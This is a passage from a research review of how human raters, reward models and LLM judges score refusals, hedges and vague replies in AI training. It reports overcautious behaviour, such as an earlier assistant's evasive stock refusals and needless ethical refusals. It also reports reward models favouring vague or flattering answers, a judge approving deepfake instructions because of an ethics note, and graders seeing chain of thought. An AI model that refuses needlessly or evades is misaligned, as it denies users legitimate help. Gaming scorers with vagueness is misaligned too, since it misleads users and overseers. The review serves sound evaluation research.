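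Lim and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Their participants most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, but it produced the most false alarms. Developers who choose the format raters prefer could therefore end up with reasoning that is pleasant to read but no easier to check.

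## How the rating question and instructions change the score

Nahar and colleagues found that people can approve of an AI's decision to abstain and still be dissatisfied with the reply. The task designer's choice of question can therefore determine whether a refusal scores well or badly.

### Asking for the helpful reply or the harmful one

Anthropic asked crowdworkers opposite questions in two tasks for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). In both tasks, they talked to a model and chose between two possible replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with something like editing a document and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply.

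Suppose one reply gives the bank robber a plan and the other refuses. A worker asked to pick the more harmful reply picks the plan, so the refusal counts as the better reply. A worker asked to pick the more helpful reply might well pick the plan too, but then the refusal counts as the worse reply.

Bai and colleagues found that the two kinds of judgement often conflict. When they trained reward models mainly on one kind and tested them on the other, the models did much worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, so they had learned something close to the opposite of the other quality. Models trained on a mixture could reward both appropriate help and polite refusals of harmful requests.

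The researchers began releasing these comparisons as HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues found that refusals did better in this dataset than in Arena votes. The rating question probably helps explain the difference, since Arena visitors choose the reply they prefer, while many of Anthropic's workers were looking for harm.

### Telling raters how to treat evasive replies

A worker looking for harm will find little in a stock refusal, even if it is useless. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They trace the problem to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests.

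The researchers wanted a new assistant that would still decline such requests but always explain why. To train it, they replaced human judgements of harm with judgements by an AI that followed a short list of written principles. They also gave the crowdworkers who evaluated the models a new instruction to prefer the less evasive reply, but only when both replies were equally harmless.

A tie-break can change which model wins. Suppose a cautious model gives a stock refusal to all of 100 hostile prompts, while a franker model gives a harmful reply to 40 of them and a harmless explanation to the other 60. Raters looking for harm prefer the cautious model on the first 40 with or without the tie-break. Without the tie-break, they might also prefer it on 40 of the other 60, giving it 80 wins. With the tie-break, they should prefer the explanation on all 60, so the cautious model wins only 40 comparisons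 and loses overall.

The effect was smaller in Anthropic's data. Bai and colleagues compared a model trained only to be helpful with one trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. They say the two models' harmlessness scores would have differed more without the new instruction.

The instruction also makes the main result harder to interpret. Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human feedback. But they were told to favour non-evasive replies, which the researchers had trained the new assistant to give. Some of its lead in harmlessness may therefore reflect how directly it replied rather than how harmless its replies were.

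The rule is sensible, because when two replies are equally safe, the one with an explanation gives the user more. But it doesn't cover cases where one reply is slightly riskier and far more useful. OpenAI's more recent *Model Spec* covers more cases, including partial help with dangerous requests, although it describes how models should behave rather than how annotators should score their replies.

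In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of raters checked replies for a list of errors, including refusal. Refusal counted as an error only if the request was reasonable, and the published instructions allowed it if the request was "unsafe or impossible." A poor attempt at a reasonable request did not count as a refusal.

A different group of raters scored the same replies from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important and imagining how happy they would be as the user. A justified refusal would therefore pass the error check but could still get a very low overall score.

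### How much refusals count in an overall score

Hosking and colleagues used the error reports to work out what the overall scores captured. The 900 replies were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, taken from four models and the datasets' reference texts. The researchers used a Lasso regression, which predicts the overall score from the errors and drops those that add little to the prediction. Each error's weight is the expected fall in the score when that error is present.

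Six of the ten error types lowered the score, and refusal lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of information in the request had much smaller effects. One likely reason is that factual errors take more work to spot than refusals. Raters' agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The exact weight of refusals is uncertain because the estimate is based on only about 17 of them. Each of the five sources supplied 180 replies, and refusal rates ranged from zero for the reference texts to 3.3% for one of the models. Raters were right to mark these refusals down, since the requests were ordinary ones that a model had little reason to decline. A clearer fault is that the overall scores fell so little for factual errors.

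### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking and colleagues then tested whether a reply's tone affects the errors that raters notice. They gave models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. One group of raters checked the replies for errors, another scored their overall quality and a third rated their assertiveness. The researchers checked a sample of the replies themselves to estimate the true error rates.

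| Instruction to the model | Replies with a factual error, according to raters | Replies with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported the most errors in the cautious replies and the fewest in the assertive ones, the reverse of what the researchers found. They reported over half the researchers' error rate for cautious replies but less than a tenth of it for assertive ones. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the cautious replies contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

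The size of this effect is uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 replies of each kind. Their percentages correspond to 14 faulty replies out of 57 assertive ones and 6 out of 48 cautious ones. The gap between raters and researchers was 17 percentage points wider for assertive replies, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 32 points if we treat every reply as independent. The researchers acknowledge that their own judgements were not strictly unbiased.

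Cautious replies also received the lowest scores for overall quality, but this is weaker evidence of bias because the instruction changed more than the tone. It raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, although the researchers excluded refusals when they compared error rates. Some replies also deserved a low score for their content, such as one in which a model asked how to make sloe gin claimed not to know much about it and explained how to make regular gin instead.

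### Doubt in preference data

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar bias in data that developers use for training. They searched four preference datasets for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", and of doubt, such as "I'm not sure". They compared how often each appeared in the texts that annotators chose and in those they rejected. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, shows how often annotators chose a text that contained each kind of expression.

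| Expression | Share of chosen texts containing it | Share of rejected texts containing it | How often such texts were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48.0% |
| Doubt | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47.1% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against doubt but not towards certainty. The data clearly support the claim about certainty. The evidence for a bias against doubt is weaker, since texts expressing doubt did only about one percentage point worse than texts expressing certainty.

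The gap was somewhat larger in direct comparisons, where annotators preferred doubtful texts 8% less often than certain ones. But they preferred plain text to both kinds, by a margin of 9% in each case, so it would be just as accurate to say that they liked plain statements best.

Annotators may also have preferred texts without doubt partly because more of them were correct. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine models multiple-choice questions, answers expressing doubt were right 32% of the time and answers expressing certainty 53% of the time. The preference data may have a similar pattern, but the researchers did not compare hedged and unhedged versions of the same answer, which would show whether annotators disliked the hedging itself. One of the four datasets has "synthetic" in its name, so some of the choices may not be human.

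Arena voters penalize expressions of doubt much less than refusals. The penalty could still affect training, because a reward model trained on these datasets scored expressions of doubt far below plain statements.

The more recent results from Caoui and from Nahar and colleagues also suggest that people dislike doubt. But neither isolates the effect of a hedge, because a reply can seem tentative when it gives no answer, or confident because it is well informed.

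### When people need the doubt

People respond differently to doubt when they have to act on an answer. Zhou and colleagues had participants play a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries, with help from an AI called Marvin. Players could either rely on Marvin's answer or choose to look up the capital later for no points. If they relied on Marvin, they gained a point when it was right and lost one when it was wrong, so relying on an answer was worthwhile if it was more than 50% likely to be right.

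In the first version, 25 people saw only the opening words of each answer, such as "I think it's...". They relied on about 90% of openings that expressed certainty and about 90% of plain statements, but chose to look up the answer for about 90% of openings that expressed doubt. People therefore take a plain statement as a confident one, so a model that leaves out its doubts comes across as confident rather than neutral.

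Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds each and learned after every round whether they had decided well. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always or never relied on Marvin would finish with zero points.

| Marvin's wording | Good decisions while the wording was unreliable | Good decisions in reliable rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always matched whether the answer was right | – | 97% |
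| Sometimes confident when wrong, early on | 76% | 86% |
| Sometimes doubtful when right, early on | 66% | 98% |

Players used Marvin's doubt very well when it reliably indicated a wrong answer. If Marvin made five confident errors in the first 20 rounds, players were still making worse decisions after its wording had become reliable. Too much doubt hurt players more at first, but they recovered fully. These figures somewhat overstate how well people did, because the researchers removed the worst-performing 20% of participants to exclude those who were not trying.

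The game rewards hedges that raters slightly penalise when they compare two replies. Players lose a point for choosing a confident error, which raters can do without consequence. Asking raters "Which answer would you act on without checking?" might therefore measure a hedge's value better than asking which reply they prefer.

Doubt is useful in this way only if it reflects how likely the model is to be wrong. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) examines this problem and cites a study by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) of how phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." affect people's reliance and trust.

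### Vague criteria and forced answers

Even when the question stays the same, a rater may score an identical reply differently on another occasion, as Ghafouri and colleagues found. When a user asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, the AI avoided taking a position, and one annotator rated its reply 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. In a conversation about slavery and racism, the AI agreed that it would be best to change the topic, and that reply got 90 and 59.

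Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the annotators had no fixed standard. A neutral reply can seem balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which of these comes to mind. This is plausible, but it is the researchers' interpretation, and they did not ask the annotators. They selected these cases because the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so the cases do not show how often this happens.

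Vague criteria cause a different problem when each rater has a fixed interpretation of a word such as "helpful". Each rater then gives consistent scores, so repeating the question will not reveal the misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they read the criteria, or comparing how different groups apply them. They also advise replacing broad terms with specific ones, such as "accurate" and "complete", and giving examples of each.

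A rule such as "refusal is allowed if the request is unsafe" leaves raters with the difficult task of deciding what is unsafe. Ghafouri and colleagues examined ratings of how harmful various requests were. One annotator rated one request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and another such request 0. That person would presumably approve of refusing the first request and object to refusing the second.

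Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. Some of these annotators may have noticed real differences, because a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and annotators rated one wording of the reactor request 15 points higher on average than the other.

Many forms also give raters no way to record that they don't know. Someone with no knowledge of chemistry may be unable to tell whether a model was right to withhold a procedure, but still has to enter a score. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that adding an "I don't know" option to opinion surveys dramatically changes the pattern of answers. They recommend adding an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option to rating forms and not penalising raters who choose it.

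A tie is a poor substitute for a "cannot judge" option, because a tie means that the rater considers the replies equally good. If many raters chose "cannot judge" for a refusal, the developer would know to consult an expert or write a clearer policy instead of collecting more votes. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether these changes produce better training data.

### Scoring correctness, withholding and satisfaction separately

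A better form would have raters answer three questions: whether the reply's claims are correct, whether any withholding was justified, and how satisfied the user would be. The table gives answers for four possible replies to the question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets. The satisfaction scores are invented.

| Reply | Are its claims correct? | Was it right to withhold? | Satisfaction (1–5) |
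|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate warning about the interaction | Yes | Nothing withheld | 5 |
| "Yes, they're completely safe together." | No | Nothing withheld | 4 |
| "I don't know", from a model that lacks the information | No claim to check | Yes | 1 |
| "I can't discuss medicines." | No claim to check | No | 1 |

On satisfaction alone, the dangerous falsehood ranks just behind the accurate warning, and the honest abstention scores like the needless refusal. The other two columns distinguish them.

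This only works if raters can answer each question independently, which Hosking and colleagues partly tested. They showed raters some replies that a model had written for a different prompt. Such a reply is irrelevant but can still be factually correct. The instructions told raters to judge each error separately and explained that correct but irrelevant information should pass the check for factual errors.

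Raters correctly marked the mismatched replies as irrelevant. They reported no more refusals in them than in the matching replies, but they did report more factual errors and self-contradictions. The researchers suspect that a poor first impression influenced raters' other answers. Raters can apparently recognise a refusal whatever they think of the reply, but their opinion of it seems to have more influence on their judgements of correctness. The test did not cover whether a refusal was right, which is harder to judge.

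The order of the questions may matter as well. When raters checked replies for a list of errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed the reported errors more closely than those of raters who had not seen the list. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, because the list drew raters' attention to those errors. Part of the reason may be that the same person gave both answers, so a rater who disliked a reply could mark it down twice.

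Giving each question to a different group of raters would therefore be safer. Fact-checkers with access to sources could judge correctness, people trained on the policy could judge whether withholding was right, and ordinary users could rate their satisfaction. This would cost more. Hosking and colleagues paid raters £0.60 to check a pair of replies for errors, twice what they paid for a pair of overall scores.

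Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend rating specific qualities separately, but they did not test this. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data comes closest to a test of training on separate judgements. Reward models trained on both kinds of judgement learned to score both qualities. However, workers judged the two qualities in different conversations, so the result does not show how well several scores for the same reply would work.

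A developer would still have to combine the three scores to train a model. If satisfaction counts for most of the total, the false reassurance about ibuprofen will again score higher than "I don't know". The developer could instead give no credit for satisfaction when a reply's claims are false. Either way, the developer would make the trade-off openly, rather than leaving each rater to make it while choosing a single number.

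## How reward models and automated judges score withheld answers

People can score only a small fraction of the replies that a language model writes during training, so developers leave the rest to reward models and LLM judges. An LLM judge is an ordinary language model that follows written instructions to score a reply or pick the better of two. If either kind of scorer misjudges withheld answers, training passes the mistake on to the model being trained.

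### From votes to rewards

Reward models learn from votes through the pairwise formula introduced earlier, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, call the Bradley–Terry model. Rearranged, it gives the difference between the scores of replies A and B that matches a given split of votes:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\left(\frac{\text{votes for } A}{\text{votes for } B}\right)$$

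In an invented example, 51 raters prefer an answer to a refusal and 4 prefer the refusal. The answer's score should then be higher by ln(51/4), or about 2.5 points. This calculation leaves out ties.

Developers then train the language model to write high-scoring replies, usually with a deduction for straying from the original model. If $\beta$ is the strength of that deduction, the ideal result of training is

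$$\text{new odds of refusing} = \text{old odds} \times e^{-(r_{\text{answer}} - r_{\text{refusal}})/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model refuses a request half the time. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model refuses about 7% of the time, the same as the share of raters who chose the refusal. With $\beta = 0.5$, it refuses only about 0.6% of the time, so training can almost eliminate a kind of reply that some raters preferred.

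A reward model also has to score replies to requests that nobody has voted on. If most of the refusals in its training data were needless, it may learn to give low scores to refusals in general, including refusals of dangerous requests.

### How reward models score doubt

In the preference data that Zhou and colleagues studied, annotators only slightly disliked expressions of doubt, but a reward model trained on such data scored them far below plain statements. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in newer reward models.

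The experiment used questions with known answers from four datasets covering school mathematics, academic subjects and general reasoning. Each answer appeared in two versions, "The answer is..." and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". Both versions gave the same answer, so any difference in score must come from the expression of doubt.

Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model that is good at a task should score a plain right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. This order matches OpenAI's, except that it leaves out "no answer".

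The table gives simple averages of the published results for five reward models and four datasets. The last column shows the results after a correction described below.

| Result of the comparison | Original models | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | 17% | 60% |
| Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer | 44% | 66% |
| Plain right answer beats hedged right answer, on questions the reward model gets right | 92% | 65% |
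| Plain right answer beats hedged right answer, on questions the reward model gets wrong | 81% | 40% |

Adding doubt to a right answer made the reward models 22.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to score it above a wrong one. The implied rate fell from about 66% to 44%, so the models usually scored a hedged right answer below a plainly stated wrong one. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for an older model, DeBERTa, to 30.6 points for the smallest of the newer ones. DeBERTa's accuracy had less room to fall because it preferred the right answer only about half the time even without the hedge.

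The reward models favoured plain statements almost as strongly on questions they got wrong as on questions they got right. Judged by accuracy, this is a bias, because it discourages doubt even when it is justified.

The test used only one phrase to express doubt, and every reply contained an answer, so it doesn't show how the same reward models would score "I don't know".

### Removing the bias against doubt

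A reward model converts the question and reply into a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, and calculates the score from that list. Fein and colleagues averaged the lists for hedged answers and for plain answers, then subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents hedging. Their correction removes this direction from the list for each new reply before the model calculates the score:

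$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

In a simplified example, two numbers represent each answer, and the score is the first number plus 0.8 times the second. A plain answer is (5, 2) and scores 6.6. Adding a hedge changes only the second number, so the answer becomes (5, −1) and scores 4.2. The correction sets the second number to 0, so both answers score 5.

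The method does not require retraining the reward model and needed only about 500 examples from most of the datasets. After the researchers applied it, adding a hedge to a right answer changed each model's accuracy by less than 4 points. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

The correction also has a drawback. Under the researchers' ranking, a right answer should never score lower for being stated plainly, but after the correction the reward model scored the hedged version higher about a third of the time, even on questions it got right. However, its preference for plain answers now depended much more on whether it got the question right.

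Another test suggests that some of the preference for confidence was useful. Fein and colleagues labelled answers as low, medium or high confidence, then measured the correlation between the label each reward model scored highest and whether that model had picked the right answer. The full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the model that originally did best. A half-strength correction left that model's result almost unchanged, so developers would need to adjust the correction for each reward model.

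Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected scores, so it is unclear how much more often such a model would express doubt. They also used questions with answers that are easy to check, unlike many questions people ask chatbots.

### Vague answers

A model can give a vague answer to avoid committing itself without admitting doubt. Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions, mostly about language technology research, to test how automated scorers treat vagueness. GPT-4o wrote two versions of each answer, one specific and one made up of broad claims. Three people compared each pair, and the researchers used the majority choice as the human verdict.

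Scores from four reward models contradicted that verdict more than half the time on average, which is worse than chance. These models and three LLM judges favoured the vague answers much more than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements attract less criticism because they are harder to prove false. For example, it is almost impossible to dispute that exercise "supports health", but the claim that it lowers inflammation by reducing visceral fat could turn out to be wrong.

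Vagueness was one of five features they studied, along with length, lists, jargon and flattery. They write that these features were nearly three times more predictive of reward models' choices than of people's. The difference in sign is more important, because the average correlation was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people, which means people slightly disliked the features that reward models favored.

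The bias may begin as a small imbalance in the training data. When only one of two replies contained jargon, annotators chose that reply 54.4% of the time. Reward models trained on that data favoured jargon so strongly that they disagreed with people in over half of the test pairs.

The researchers retrained the reward models with extra examples to reduce their bias towards vagueness. They took pairs in which neither reply was vague, had GPT-4o rewrite the losing reply to make it vague, and kept the other reply as the winner. The models' disagreement with people about vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, and their general performance barely changed. The same method slightly increased disagreement about lists and flattery.

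These two biases could train a model to be evasive when its answer is uncertain. It might write a paragraph about the many factors that affect drug interactions instead of "I'm not certain, but I think ibuprofen can weaken some of those tablets". The vague answer sounds more assured but is less useful to the user. This is an inference, because neither study compared hedged answers with vague ones.

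### Scores for different kinds of refusal

Partial compliance is also deliberately vague, but reward models seem to undervalue it. Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and GPT-4o score their five response strategies. GPT-4o rated each reply from −3 to +3 for how appropriate and helpful it was and how well it balanced safety with usefulness.

The researchers used 45 innocent-sounding questions, including the 20 from their user study, and 440 that sounded harmful. The scorers saw each question by itself, with a benign motive, and with a malicious one.

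Automated scorers often ranked partial compliance last among the four strategies that withhold something, although people had rated it far above the other three. When the motive was malicious, several scorers ranked direct refusal, the strategy people liked least, first.

This seems to conflict with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that reward models favour vague answers. The choice of models is unlikely to explain the difference, because two of the reward models in each study appear to share the same base model and training data. A more likely explanation is the reply that the vague one was compared with. Broad claims may look thorough beside a specific answer to a technical question, but like an unsafe attempt to help beside a clear refusal of a suspicious request. The training data also included safety examples, which probably trained the models to reward refusals in such cases.

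The low scores may not be a mistake. People rated replies to their own requests, including how satisfied and frustrated they felt, but when the motive is known to be malicious, there is good reason to score a refusal higher. Partial compliance also hides the decision to withhold, which could justify a lower score for honesty.

A low score for partial compliance would be harder to defend when an innocent-sounding question has a benign motive. But Zheng and colleagues write that, for innocent-sounding questions, most reward models favoured full and partial compliance unless the motive was malicious, which is difficult to reconcile with their statement that partial compliance often came last under all conditions. Their evidence that reward models undervalue partial compliance is therefore strongest for malicious motives, where low scores are easiest to justify.

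The scorers also disagreed with one another. On the harmful-sounding questions, two reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. A developer's choice of reward model could therefore affect how readily the trained model refuses.

Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal. They suggest that reward models are partly responsible, which is plausible, but they did not show that developers had trained the nine models with similar rewards.

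### LLM judges and ethical refusals

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, used two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Meta's open model Llama 3 70B, to evaluate the 49,938 Chatbot Arena comparisons from the earlier study. Each judge received the prompt and both replies without the models' names, then chose the better reply or a tie.

The scores in the table count each tie as half a win.

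| Kind of response | Win rate: users | Win rate: GPT-4o | Win rate: Llama | Score: users | Score: GPT-4o | Score: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 46% | 50% | 51.5 | 50.5 | 51.5 |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 27% | 24% | 35.5 | 34.0 | 28.5 |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 31% | 27% | 28.5 | 40.5 | 34.5 |

With ties counted as half a win, GPT-4o scored ethical refusals 12 points higher than users did, and Llama scored them 6 points higher. Neither judge scored technical refusals higher than users did. Both judges scored ethical refusals above technical ones, the reverse of the users' ranking. Ethical refusals won nearly four times as often with GPT-4o as with users, but that ratio exaggerates the difference because the judges called far fewer ties, which gave every kind of response more wins.

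Pasch also ran a regression that controlled for the length of both replies and their similarity to the prompt. An ethical refusal lowered the win rate by 32 points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. For technical refusals, the reductions were 20, 20 and 29 points. Combining the win and loss regressions, with each tie counted as half a win, gives penalties for ethical refusals of 30, 9 and 20 points, so ties alone don't explain why the judges penalized these refusals less than users did.

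Pasch calls this a "moderation bias" and suggests that it comes from safety training. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model acting as a judge may recognise an ethical refusal as the behaviour it learned. The explanation fits the results, but Pasch acknowledges that the study does not establish the cause.

Arena voters also differ from the judges in that a refusal denies them something they asked for, while a judge only reads about the refusal. Paid annotators are in a similar position to the judges, and in Anthropic's data they often preferred refusals of harmful requests. Researchers could test how much of the gap comes from safety training by asking paid annotators to compare the same Arena replies. If the annotators agreed with GPT-4o, the users' personal stake would be the better explanation.

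Pasch does not claim that either the users or the judges are right. Judged by harm, the judges' leniency is an improvement if it mostly applies to dangerous requests, but a mistake if they also favor refusals to write harmless jokes. In the earlier study, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals. Comparing the judges' votes on flagged and unflagged prompts would be a simple way to distinguish these possibilities, but Pasch did not do this.

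One example suggests that an LLM judge can mistake talk about ethics for safe behaviour. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a request, written in Telugu, for ways to run a deepfake advertising campaign without the spokesperson's permission. One model gave step-by-step instructions and added a short section on ethics. An LLM judge accepted the reply, citing the ethics section.

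If LLM judges favour moral language, training on their scores could encourage refusals on ethical grounds, which users like least. Li and colleagues found that ethics is already the most common reason models give for refusing.

### When developers combine automated scores

Automated scores can therefore be too low for justified doubt and too high for needless refusals. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) train on harmless prompts using the average of the scores from a Skywork reward model and a GPT-5-mini judge. Three of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested are also from the Skywork family.

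Averaging scores does not cancel the errors if each scorer misjudges a different kind of reply. The numbers below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reply to a harmless question | Deserved score | Reward model | LLM judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer with a justified hedge | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Needless ethical refusal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The average is too low for the hedged answer and too high for the refusal, so the hedged answer leads by only 0.3 points when it should lead by 0.7. As a result, training reinforces it less strongly.

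For harmful prompts, Kim and Kumar instead use a safety reward equal to 1 minus the harmfulness rating that OpenAI's moderation tool gives the final answer. A curt refusal and a helpful but safe explanation can both score close to 1, so this reward does not favor explanations over curt refusals. OpenAI's safe-completion method avoids this problem by multiplying safety by helpfulness. Kim and Kumar instead mix harmless prompts into the training, partly to stop the model from learning to refuse everything.

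Kim and Kumar also score the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. On harmful prompts, they reward the model for exploring harmful ideas in the trace, and separately for giving a safe final answer. By contrast, OpenAI (2026) says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that its automated graders do not see the trace during reinforcement learning. But Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses recent OpenAI models for which graders did see it in some of the training. A grader that sees only the final answer cannot reward a trace for sounding persuasive, or mark an answer down because its trace sounds unsure.
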